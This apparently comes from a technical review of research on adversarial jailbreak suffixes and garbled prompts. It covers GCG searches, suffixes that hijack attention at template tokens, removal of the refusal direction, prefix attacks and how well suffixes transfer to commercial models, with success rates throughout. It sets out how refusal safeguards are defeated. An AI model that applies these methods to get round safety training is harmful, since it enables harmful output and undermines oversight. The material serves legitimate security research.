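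Token order matters, though, so the prompts are not simply lists of keywords. Shuffling the tokens before the last one nearly always ruined the continuation, although the researchers had expected them to work in any order. The average similarity to the original continuation was 0.06, where 1 means identical wording. Shuffling can break up words that span several tokens, which may explain part of the effect.

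The best evidence that these sequences are damaged language comes from running the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61 per cent of the tokens without changing the continuation. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third". Pythia still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury" after they deleted "the Government for". As with the nonsense sequences, the last token was the hardest to delete, and shuffling was just as destructive. A passage cut down this way can also look like gibberish, although every word in it came from a normal sentence.

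The researchers could remove unused tokens from 86 per cent of the garbled prompts for Pythia-12B but only 27 per cent for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six models trained as an assistant. All six are small and now dated. The targets were sentences about particular subjects, so a prompt could help by naming the subject. A suffix that overcomes a refusal may contain fewer keywords, because the request before it already names the subject.

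### Can people tell which tokens matter?

The four researchers also tested whether people could identify the important tokens. They looked at each garbled prompt and its output, and marked individual tokens as important or unimportant for that output. They saw the tokens in random order so that judging one would not systematically affect the next. In one case, a garbled prompt ending in "Railroad serves" and an unusual character had produced "the city of Terre Haute, Indiana", and the annotator marked "Railroad" as important.

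At least one of four authors labelled each of 1,971 tokens. On a sample of about 50, all four agreed on 63.3 per cent of the tokens, and at least three agreed on 89.8 per cent. Labelling by coin toss would have given 12.5 and 62.5 per cent.

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked their labels against the replacement test. The main text gives a median of 2 working substitutes for the tokens they had marked as important and 15 for the others. The figure for the others is probably 35, because the full results give 35 for them and 15 for all tokens together. In either case, the tokens marked as important were usually harder to replace, which is hard to explain as pure noise.

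But the annotators had seen the output before they chose. Once someone knows that a prompt produced a sentence about a city in Indiana, "Railroad serves" is an obvious choice. The test therefore shows that people can explain a garbled prompt after the fact, not that they could have predicted its effect. The annotators had also designed the study, and they may have known from their other experiments which tokens tended to matter. A test with outsiders who saw only the prompts would be much harder to pass.

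### Gibberish that models can translate back

The most ambitious case for meaning comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of sentences that models could turn back into the originals. Their search raises the following sum over several models and several instructions, such as a request to translate the text into natural language:

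score(x) = sum of log p(original sentence | x, instruction)

Here *x* is the garbled version. Duan and colleagues used two models to search for it, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The search starts with the words of the original in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. As in GCG, the program uses each model's gradient to choose tokens to swap. Because the models have different tokenizers, it converts each candidate back to text before scoring it. It then keeps the candidate with the best total score across the two models.

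They then tested whether models could answer plain English questions about the garbled text. One set of 100 texts gave facts about invented companies and people, so a model couldn't answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o, all released before 2025.

| Test | Models | Original text | Shuffled words with exclamation marks | Garbled text from the search |
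|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Not used in the search | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The models not used in the search kept 62 per cent of their normal accuracy on arithmetic, while the two used in the search kept 42 per cent. As with Gemini Pro, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the effect came from an accident in particular models' weights. Chat training doesn't seem essential either, since two base models without it answered 38 and 42 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems after seeing eight examples in normal English.

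Models could be doing much of this by picking out keywords. One fact was that a company called EcoGardens had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. The garbled version still contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative", among fragments of German and computer code. A model asked which company launched the initiative only needs to find the name. The scoring also looked for exact keywords, so one surviving word could be enough for an answer to be marked correct.

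Duan and colleagues included the arithmetic problems partly to rule this out. One begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." To find the total number of arms, a model has to match the 7 with the 5 and the single seastar with the 14. The garbled version contains all these numbers, but their order no longer shows which belong together. A model might still work it out, since starfish usually have five arms.

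They also compared their garbled texts with versions that kept only the most influential words of the original. With 70 per cent of the words left, Llama-3-70B solved 24 per cent of the problems, against 75 per cent for the garbled versions. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the shortened version of Carly's problem lost the number 14, which made it impossible to solve.

The shuffled texts are a fairer control. They contained all the original words, but models did much worse on them than on the strings the search found, so keywords in a random order are not enough. The search must have added something, perhaps a more helpful word order or surrounding tokens that discourage wrong readings. The strings could still be damaged language, as long as damaged language can include clues about how to repair it.

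Duan and colleagues acknowledge that words from the original inevitably remain. When they barred those words from the search and started it without them, the results were much worse. This is direct evidence that the readable words matter, although Duan and colleagues don't report how much accuracy fell. They suspect a better search could succeed without the words, which is possible but untested.

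They also trained models on garbled instructions. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each one with a garbled version, leaving the answers in normal language. GPT-4o then compared replies from these models with replies from models trained on the readable instructions. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8 per cent of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2 per cent for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.7 per cent, almost a tie, though another passage in the paper gives 48.8.

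A tie between garbled and readable instructions would mean little if the models had learned everything from the answers. Training models with blank instructions tests this possibility. On a collection of standard tests, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0 per cent after training on readable instructions, 74.8 per cent on garbled ones and 63.1 per cent on blank ones. Garbled instructions therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit that readable ones had over blank ones. For Llama-3-8B the scores were 55.7, 54.7 and 51.6 per cent, so even readable instructions had a much smaller benefit.

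In a further test, Duan and colleagues trained four models on garbled arithmetic problems. These models solved 31.8 per cent of new garbled problems, while models trained on readable problems solved 20.6 per cent. The gibberish must therefore contain regularities that a model can learn. These need not be hidden meanings, however. The same search produced the training and test problems, so the models may have learned which kinds of junk tokens to ignore.

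### Do models respond to patterns that people don't see?

That study's title refers to a well-known 2019 paper on image classifiers by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* proposed that these classifiers rely on real patterns that people can't see, and that tiny changes to a picture fool them by altering those patterns.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, such as cats and dogs, with the label *y* equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

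average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after someone has made the most damaging small change *δ* to each image:

average of the lowest possible value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Suppose a feature's average agreement is 0.3 and a small change to the picture can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can lower the agreement to −0.2, which makes the feature point to the wrong class. Normal training rewards a classifier for using any helpful feature, whether or not a person would recognise it.

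To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class. A picture might still look exactly like a dog to a person while the classifier labelled it a cat. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, using the wrong labels, so the training set looked entirely mislabelled to a person.

The new classifier still worked on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, its accuracy was 63.3 per cent when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, but accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The invisible changes must have contained information about what real cats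 and dogs look like.

Not all adversarial images work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite exceptions, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Adversarial images therefore seem to include both noise and hidden patterns.

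Some researchers also question how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are as real and useful as the features people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Word fragments would be the obvious equivalent in text. "Apo" means nothing to most readers, but a model may have learned to associate it with birds because it begins the name of a bird family. If so, damaged language and hidden patterns can't be clearly separated.

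The experiments on text have not yet ruled out human-readable cues as the experiment on images did. Ilyas and colleagues made sure that what people could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer, so the classifier could have learned the right one only from hidden features. In the garbled instructions that Duan and colleagues used for training, the readable words pointed to the right answer, and the training may have worked mostly because of them. An equivalent test would use garbled instructions whose readable words suggested one task but whose overall effect on the model matched another. If a new model trained on them learned the second task, it couldn't have learned it from the readable words.

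Few of the tokens in the LM Babel messages came from their targets, which is some evidence that fragments don't explain everything. The other tokens may have included translations or related words, which a count of shared tokens would miss. If they didn't, the LM Babel messages are more likely to be noise or hidden patterns than the garbled prompts about soil and stars are.

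## What happens inside the model?

A nonsense sequence might trigger much the same processing inside a model as ordinary text, or it might work differently. With white-box access, researchers can record the numbers the network computes and see which rise or fall when a sequence works. They can also change some of those numbers partway through the computation and check whether the reply changes, which is much better evidence of cause. Nearly all the models in the experiments below came out before 2025, so the success rates are historical.

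### How a request reaches the reply

A model starts with one embedding for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, of which Llama-2-7B has 32. Each layer adds to the list of numbers, or vector, at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one token to another. For each position, attention gives each token up to that point a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies a transformed version of each token's vector by that token's weight and adds the results. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different weights.

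Attention in these models only carries information forwards, so a suffix can affect the positions that follow it but not the vectors at the tokens of the request before it.

The template tokens come right after the user's message, where they close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the vector at the last template token. The information that determines whether the reply starts with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" must be in that vector by the final layer, and attention has to move it there from the request.

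### Do nonsense prompts take a different route?

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared handwritten prompts with AutoPrompt's on OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small models without chat training. The prompts were meant to elicit facts, such as which continent a place is in. One handwritten prompt followed the place's name with "belongs to the continent of", while AutoPrompt's followed it with "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". On OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 46.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 28.8 per cent for the handwritten ones, although the AutoPrompt text had about 75 times the perplexity.

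The researchers then recorded which units in the feed-forward parts became active, and measured how much the active units overlapped between pairs of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. These ranges include a third kind of prompt, made of vectors that match no real token. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's kind from the activity in any one layer.

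On OPT-1.3b, handwritten prompts that activated similar units also tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.61 for pairs of AutoPrompt prompts. It fell to 0.13 when one prompt was handwritten and the other came from AutoPrompt, so for these mixed pairs, similar activity was a weak predictor of matching answers.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that training accidentally gave the models a separate pathway for unnatural text. Training was necessary, because AutoPrompt's prompts almost never produced a right answer on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b. The researchers also looked for units typical of each kind of prompt. In OPT-350m, units typical of handwritten prompts responded to words like "why" and "noticed", while those typical of AutoPrompt's prompts often responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator".

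Only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt, though looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, these units responded to more ordinary words, and handwritten and machine-made prompts tended to overlap more. The separation may therefore shrink as models grow, but two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

These results are correlational, since nobody switched the units off to see whether the answers changed. The study also had no comparison text, such as shuffled sentences or computer code, which might activate unusual units too. The low overlap counts slightly against the idea that a model repairs a nonsense prompt and then processes it like a normal sentence, but it doesn't show whether the unusual units respond to damaged language or to patterns that people miss.

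### The refusal direction

For refusals, researchers have a more specific quantity to track. They run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the vectors at one layer and position, and subtract the averages:

r = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

Scaling *r* to a length of 1 gives the refusal direction, r̂. The product x · r̂, calculated as for query and passage vectors, measures how far any vector *x* points in that direction. The model usually refuses when this value is large.

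Cakar and colleagues take this method from Arditi and colleagues, who tested it in 2024 on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To check that the direction was a cause of refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed it from the model's vectors:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Removing the direction r̂ = (1, 0) from *x* = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). With the direction removed throughout the network, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse even a request to list the benefits of yoga. Because both experiments changed the models' internal values, they are good evidence that the direction helps to control refusal in the 13 models tested.

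Arditi and colleagues also found that nonsense suffixes suppress the spread of the refusal direction through the network. This fits the removal experiment, since anything that weakens the direction enough should weaken refusal. But a suffix also changes many other values, so the suppression doesn't prove why the suffix works.

Later research suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals. The directions for safety refusals were more like each other than like the directions for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. Yet steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless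 ones.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, measured at the end of the instruction, from a direction for refusal, measured at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A suffix must be able to do something similar, since it leaves the vectors at the request's own tokens unchanged. Any sign of harm in those vectors remains, but it may not affect the reply.

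### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) investigated what stops it, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google chat model. The researchers ran 300 GCG searches, each aimed at a single harmful request, and collected 1,200 suffixes from the final and intermediate steps. Combining these with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the best worked on 20 to 60 per cent, even though each search had used only one request.

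To find out which connections mattered, the researchers took 1,000 successful prompts and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens made nearly every attack fail. Blocking attention to other groups, such as the opening words of the reply, did so only occasionally.

To test whether the attacks failed only because the model no longer started with "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to start with that word, or with filler such as spaces or punctuation. Nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a complete affirmative opening, blocking the route to the template tokens still made more than 60 per cent of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

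They also tried to make failed prompts succeed, using 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request but had opposite results. During the failed run, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded. Also copying the outputs for the first few reply tokens raised the success rate slightly, and copying more after that added little. The copied values include some information from the request and the template, so this experiment doesn't isolate the suffix as cleanly as the blocking experiment does. Together, the two experiments make a good case that the suffix acts through the template tokens, though only on Gemma 2 2B.

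### Measuring dominance

To measure how much the suffix contributes at the last template token, the researchers split that token's attention output in each layer into the parts that came from different groups of tokens. If *Y* is the total output and *Y*ₛ is the part from the suffix, then:

dominance of the suffix = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dominance scores of all the groups add up to 1. In this invented example, each vector has two entries:

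| Source | Contribution | Product with the total | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (4, 1) | 18 | 0.9 |
| Request | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Other tokens | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 20 | 1 |

The request adds something here, but its contribution is at right angles to the total, so its dominance is zero. The score measures how much of the total a group accounts for, not what that contribution does in the rest of the network.

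In one example, Ben-Tov and colleagues gave the model the same harmful request with a row of exclamation marks and then with a successful GCG suffix. With the GCG suffix, the request's dominance faded after layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15. The researchers then used 30 requests to compare GCG suffixes with other added text of similar length, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind of text. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this effect hijacking. Handwritten jailbreaks showed it much less, so persuasive text may work in a different way.

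Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was strongest in the later middle layers and reached 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, but at a correlation of 0.55, dominance accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how the suffixes rank.

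The pattern remained when the researchers repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused, which suggests that dominance isn't high simply because an attack is about to succeed. Some other property of the suffixes could still increase both their dominance and their universality.

The researchers also tested whether strong attention was necessary for the prompts to succeed. In three models, they cut the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. They used sets of prompts chosen so that about 60 per cent succeeded before this change.

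| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on a comparison of ordinary replies fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The experiment extends the causal evidence beyond Gemma and shows that a few strong links are important to these attacks. It doesn't prove that each of these links came from the suffix, because the weakened links could start anywhere in the message, including the request.

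The layers involved may differ between models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added small modules that let a model produce its output from layer 15, 18 or 21 instead of layer 32. They ran GCG separately for 150 steps at each output layer. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 2 to 4 per cent of requests at layer 15 and 28 per cent at layer 32. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 36 to 46 per cent at layer 15 and 44 to 54 per cent at layer 32.

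Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that the weakness is mostly in Llama-3's later layers but spread across depth in Llama-2. They argue that lower capability doesn't explain why early exits are safer, because adding a suffix barely changes most test scores at any exit. But the early exits were less capable even without a suffix. Llama-3 scored 31 per cent on a knowledge test at layer 15 and 62 per cent at full depth, and a less capable model may produce fewer replies that a judge counts as harmful. The paper also describes the underlying models as both "pretrained" and "safety-aligned", so it is unclear how much refusal training they had received.

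### Searching for the mechanism directly

If a suffix works by taking over the last tokens or suppressing the refusal direction, a search that aims for those effects might find better suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025) added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix. The share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11.2 to 20.9 per cent on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1 to 38.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

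This advantage largely disappeared in the 2026 comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif, two of the same researchers. On Gemma 3 12B, an attention term slightly lowered the median success rate and a refusal-direction term slightly raised it.

Cakar and colleagues went further and replaced the target string altogether. Their search lowers the square of x · r̂, so it looks for a suffix that leaves as little of the refusal direction as possible. One version does this at a single layer and position, and another averages over all of them. They compared suffixes found in 200 steps on Llama-2-7B with direct removal of the refusal direction:

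| Method | Replies without a stock refusal phrase | Replies that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Refusal direction, all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Direct removal of the direction | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broad version may have avoided more refusal phrases because refusal is spread across the network, but they acknowledge that a broader loss may simply give the search more useful gradients. Fewer refusal phrases did not mean that the model complied. Directly removing the direction led to many harmful replies, while the suffixes led to hardly any. The suffixes may have left enough of the direction in place to prevent compliance, or disrupted the reply in some other way.

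A mechanism can be essential to an attack without being a useful target for a search. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that dominance already rises during an ordinary GCG search, so rewarding it separately may add little. A suffix could also dominate the last template token but supply information that leads to a useless reply. The lack of improvement on Gemma 3 and the weak results on Llama-2 don't refute the blocking experiments, but they suggest that dominance and the refusal direction don't fully describe what a successful suffix does.

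### What if the sequence comes before the request?

Nearly all this evidence comes from suffixes, which sit next to the template tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to search for prefixes, which go before the request, and compared them with suffixes on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Model | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
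| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position was always better, and some sequences worked in a position where the search had never tested them. On Vicuna, prefixes succeeded on 83 of the 100 requests, and moving them to the end produced successes on 16 more, though trying both positions gives each sequence two chances.

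Eddoubi and colleagues then measured how much attention the reply tokens gave to the request and to the sequence. In successful suffix attacks, the suffix received more of the attention in later layers, as the hijacking account predicts. In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the request. The pattern was the same in all five models, although earlier layers gave the prefix more attention than later layers did.

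These prefixes do not fit a strict version of the attention account, in which the sequence always works by drawing attention away from the request. But the two studies measured different things. Ben-Tov and colleagues examined the last template token and included the size and direction of the vectors that attention brings there, while Eddoubi and colleagues examined reply tokens and used only the attention weights. A token can receive a lot of weight and still contribute little if its vector is small.

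Unlike a suffix, a prefix can also alter the vectors at the request's tokens, because attention only carries information forwards. The template tokens could then still attend mostly to the request but receive altered information from it. This would fit a broader version of the account, in which the last template token doesn't receive whatever normally leads to a refusal.

Eddoubi and colleagues changed the position of the sequence, so their results show that position affects success, but the attention measurements are only correlational. To test the broader account, researchers could block attention from the prefix to the request and, separately, from the prefix to the template tokens. If the attacks failed only under the first intervention, the prefix would be working by changing the request's vectors.

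### Why refusal might depend on the first few tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues call the suffix mechanism "shallow" because it acts just before the reply and in the reply's first few tokens. They connect this with a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens a model generates. "Shallow" refers here to token position, not layer depth, and the strongest correlations were in later layers.

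Suppose that, before refusal training, a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time, and goes on to answer the request in 90 per cent of those cases. Refusal training cuts the chance of "Sure" to 0.1 per cent but leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The chance of a harmful answer falls from 45 per cent to 0.09 per cent, so the model looks very safe. But a suffix that raises the chance of "Sure" back to half would restore the 45 per cent chance of a harmful answer, without having to influence anything later in the reply.

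In a model like this, the choice between answering and refusing would depend almost entirely on the vector at the last template token. A short suffix would be in a good position to change that vector because it sits close to the token. This would also help explain why GCG can succeed with a target that covers only the opening of a reply, and why copying the attention outputs at a few template tokens turned most failures into successes.

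In practice, refusal training seems to affect somewhat more than the opening of a reply. With some of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested, the model began by agreeing to help and then refused. When the researchers supplied the affirmative opening themselves, GCG suffixes still succeeded more often than a row of exclamation marks, so the suffixes did more than make the model say "Sure". Later reply tokens can still attend to the template tokens. If the template tokens carry a refusal signal, it could make the model refuse even after an affirmative opening, unless the suffix has suppressed that signal too.

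## When does a sequence found on one model work on another?

A suffix found on one model sometimes works on another, though there is no obvious reason why it should, since the search program fits it to the weights of one model or a few. Zou and colleagues cite two cases of transfer from before GCG. Sequences that Wallace and colleagues found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger version, and about half of a set of three-token prompts that Jones and colleagues found on GPT-2 made a later OpenAI model produce toxic text. The 2023 GCG suffixes attracted much more attention because they worked on commercial chat services whose weights the researchers did not have.

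### The 2023 result

Zou and colleagues used GCG to find three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third came from the four-model search described earlier, which added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three suffixes end to end to make a fourth. They tried all four on 388 new requests to five commercial models that are now long out of date.

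| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
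| Any of the four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures come from the results table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones, including 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4.

The suffixes also worked on open models that the search had not used. The success rate was close to 100 per cent on several of them, but much lower on ChatGLM-6B. On Pythia-12B, simply instructing the model to start with "Sure, here's" also worked nearly every time, so success there is weak evidence that the suffixes themselves had an effect.

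### What the headline figures count

The bottom row of the table counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes works on it, so mediocre suffixes can produce a high success rate. For example, if four suffixes each worked on 30 per cent of requests, independently of one another, at least one would work on about 76 per cent of requests (1 − 0.7⁴).

The increase depended on how much the successes overlapped. If successes on GPT-4 had been independent, the three rates in the table would imply a combined success rate of about 65 per cent, even without counting the weaker Vicuna suffix, whose rate the table omits. The actual figure was 46.9 per cent, so the suffixes tended to work on the same requests. On PaLM-2, the same calculation gives 63 per cent and the actual figure was 66.0, which suggests much less overlap.

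The PaLM-2 column is not comparable with the others, because PaLM-2 also had more chances to comply with each request. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time, but they let PaLM-2's replies vary and checked eight for each suffix. With four suffixes, one compliant reply out of 32 could make a request count as a success. A model that complies in one reply out of 20 on average has a 34 per cent chance of complying at least once in eight replies and an 81 per cent chance in 32.

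The rule is reasonable for estimating what a persistent person could achieve, since someone who can try four suffixes needs only one to work. It is a poor guide to how reliably any one suffix transfers. The third and fourth rows are better for that, although the third slightly overstates the rate because the researchers chose the better of two suffixes after seeing the results. The starting rate also matters, since GPT-4 complied with 8.0 per cent of the requests without a suffix.

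Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer suffix and responded with a request for clarification. A more capable model may sometimes resist gibberish because it detects that the message makes no sense.

### Why a longer search can transfer worse

In the run with four source models, Zou and colleagues tracked the success rate on the closed models throughout the search. It rose during the first half, while the loss was dropping quickly, then fell during the second half, even though the loss kept dropping slowly. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search exploits details of the source models that other models don't share.

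Suppose that in the first half of a search, swaps raise the probability of the target opening to 37 per cent on the source model and 17 per cent on another model. Later swaps raise it to 50 per cent on the source model, but they remove some tokens that had been helping on the other model, where the probability drops to 11 per cent. The search keeps these swaps because it uses only the source model's probability.

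The suffix with the lowest loss on the source models may therefore not work best on other models. Zou and colleagues still selected their suffixes by lowest loss, so the rates in the table may understate what GCG could achieve with a better stopping point. But the curve comes from a single run, so it can't show where the turning point usually lies.

### Did Vicuna's training explain the pattern?

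GPT-3.5 was much easier to affect than GPT-4, and the suffixes worked on Claude 2 for only eight of 388 requests (2.1 per cent). Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that newer models had become more robust, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna was therefore in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, meaning a model that learned by imitating another's answers. Research on images had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. The suffixes may therefore have worked well on GPT-3.5 because the search had used an imitation of it, and poorly on Claude 2 because the search had not used an imitation of Claude.

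The hypothesis explains the high rate on GPT-3.5 but not the rates on PaLM-2 and Claude 1. Vicuna was not an imitation of either model, yet single suffixes reached 36.1 per cent on PaLM-2 and 37.6 per cent on Claude 1. With Guanaco added to the search, the rate rose from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent on Claude 1 and fell from 34.5 to 29.1 per cent on GPT-4. The choice of source models may matter a great deal, or individual suffixes may just vary. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar text, as the idea of shared hidden patterns would predict.

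They proposed testing the hypothesis by making distilled copies of Claude and GPT-4 and searching for suffixes on those copies. They also reported that suffixes found on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate across a group of closed models than suffixes from other sources. But if the hypothesis is right, those suffixes should have an advantage on Claude in particular, and an average over several models can't show whether they do.

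### A test on thirteen open models

The title of the 2023 paper calls its attacks "universal and transferable", and many readers concluded that a suffix from one model would generally work on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models, which are also dated now. (They use "universal" for success across models, which this reference calls transfer.)

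They repeated the GCG searches on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, but made three runs of each and averaged the results. They also used a more varied set of requests, since 25 of those in the original collection contained the word "bomb". A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, instead of a program that looked for stock refusal phrases. Finally, they subtracted the success rate without a suffix:

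increase = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

A model that complied with 12 per cent of requests without a suffix and 20 per cent with one would score 8 points. Negative differences counted as zero.

Only some of the suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The suffixes failed on OpenChat-3.5, and the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search, which should have made success easier than in the 2023 tests.

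The three families that resisted most, Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Most of the others had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Meade and colleagues therefore tried searching on the preference-optimised models. The resulting suffixes did not transfer consistently either. They failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and many barely worked on the model they came from. On Llama-2-13B, the average increase was 4.0 points after up to 24 hours of searching per suffix.

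### Learning to refuse without learning to resist

A model made by Meade and colleagues shows the contrast between the two kinds of training most clearly. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training, on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model, DistilLlama2, learned to refuse very well. Across five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, it gave harmful replies 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.0 per cent for a preference-optimised Starling model.

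But GCG raised the success rate on DistilLlama2 sharply within the first few steps, while progress on Llama-2-7B-Chat was slow and uneven. Like DistilLlama2, two other fine-tuned models, Saferpaca and SelfAlign, refused nearly all harmful requests, but GCG quickly succeeded against them. These models would have scored almost as well as the resistant ones on ordinary safety tests.

DistilLlama2 also allows a small version of the test that Zou and colleagues had asked for, because it was distilled from a known model. If distillation makes suffixes transfer, those found on DistilLlama2 should work on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues included DistilLlama2 among 21 sources of suffixes, and suffixes from even the best source other than Llama-2-7B-Chat itself had almost no effect on that model. So imitating a model's answers is not enough to make suffixes transfer back to it. The hypothesis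 might still hold for GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was so resistant that few suffixes from any source had much chance of working.

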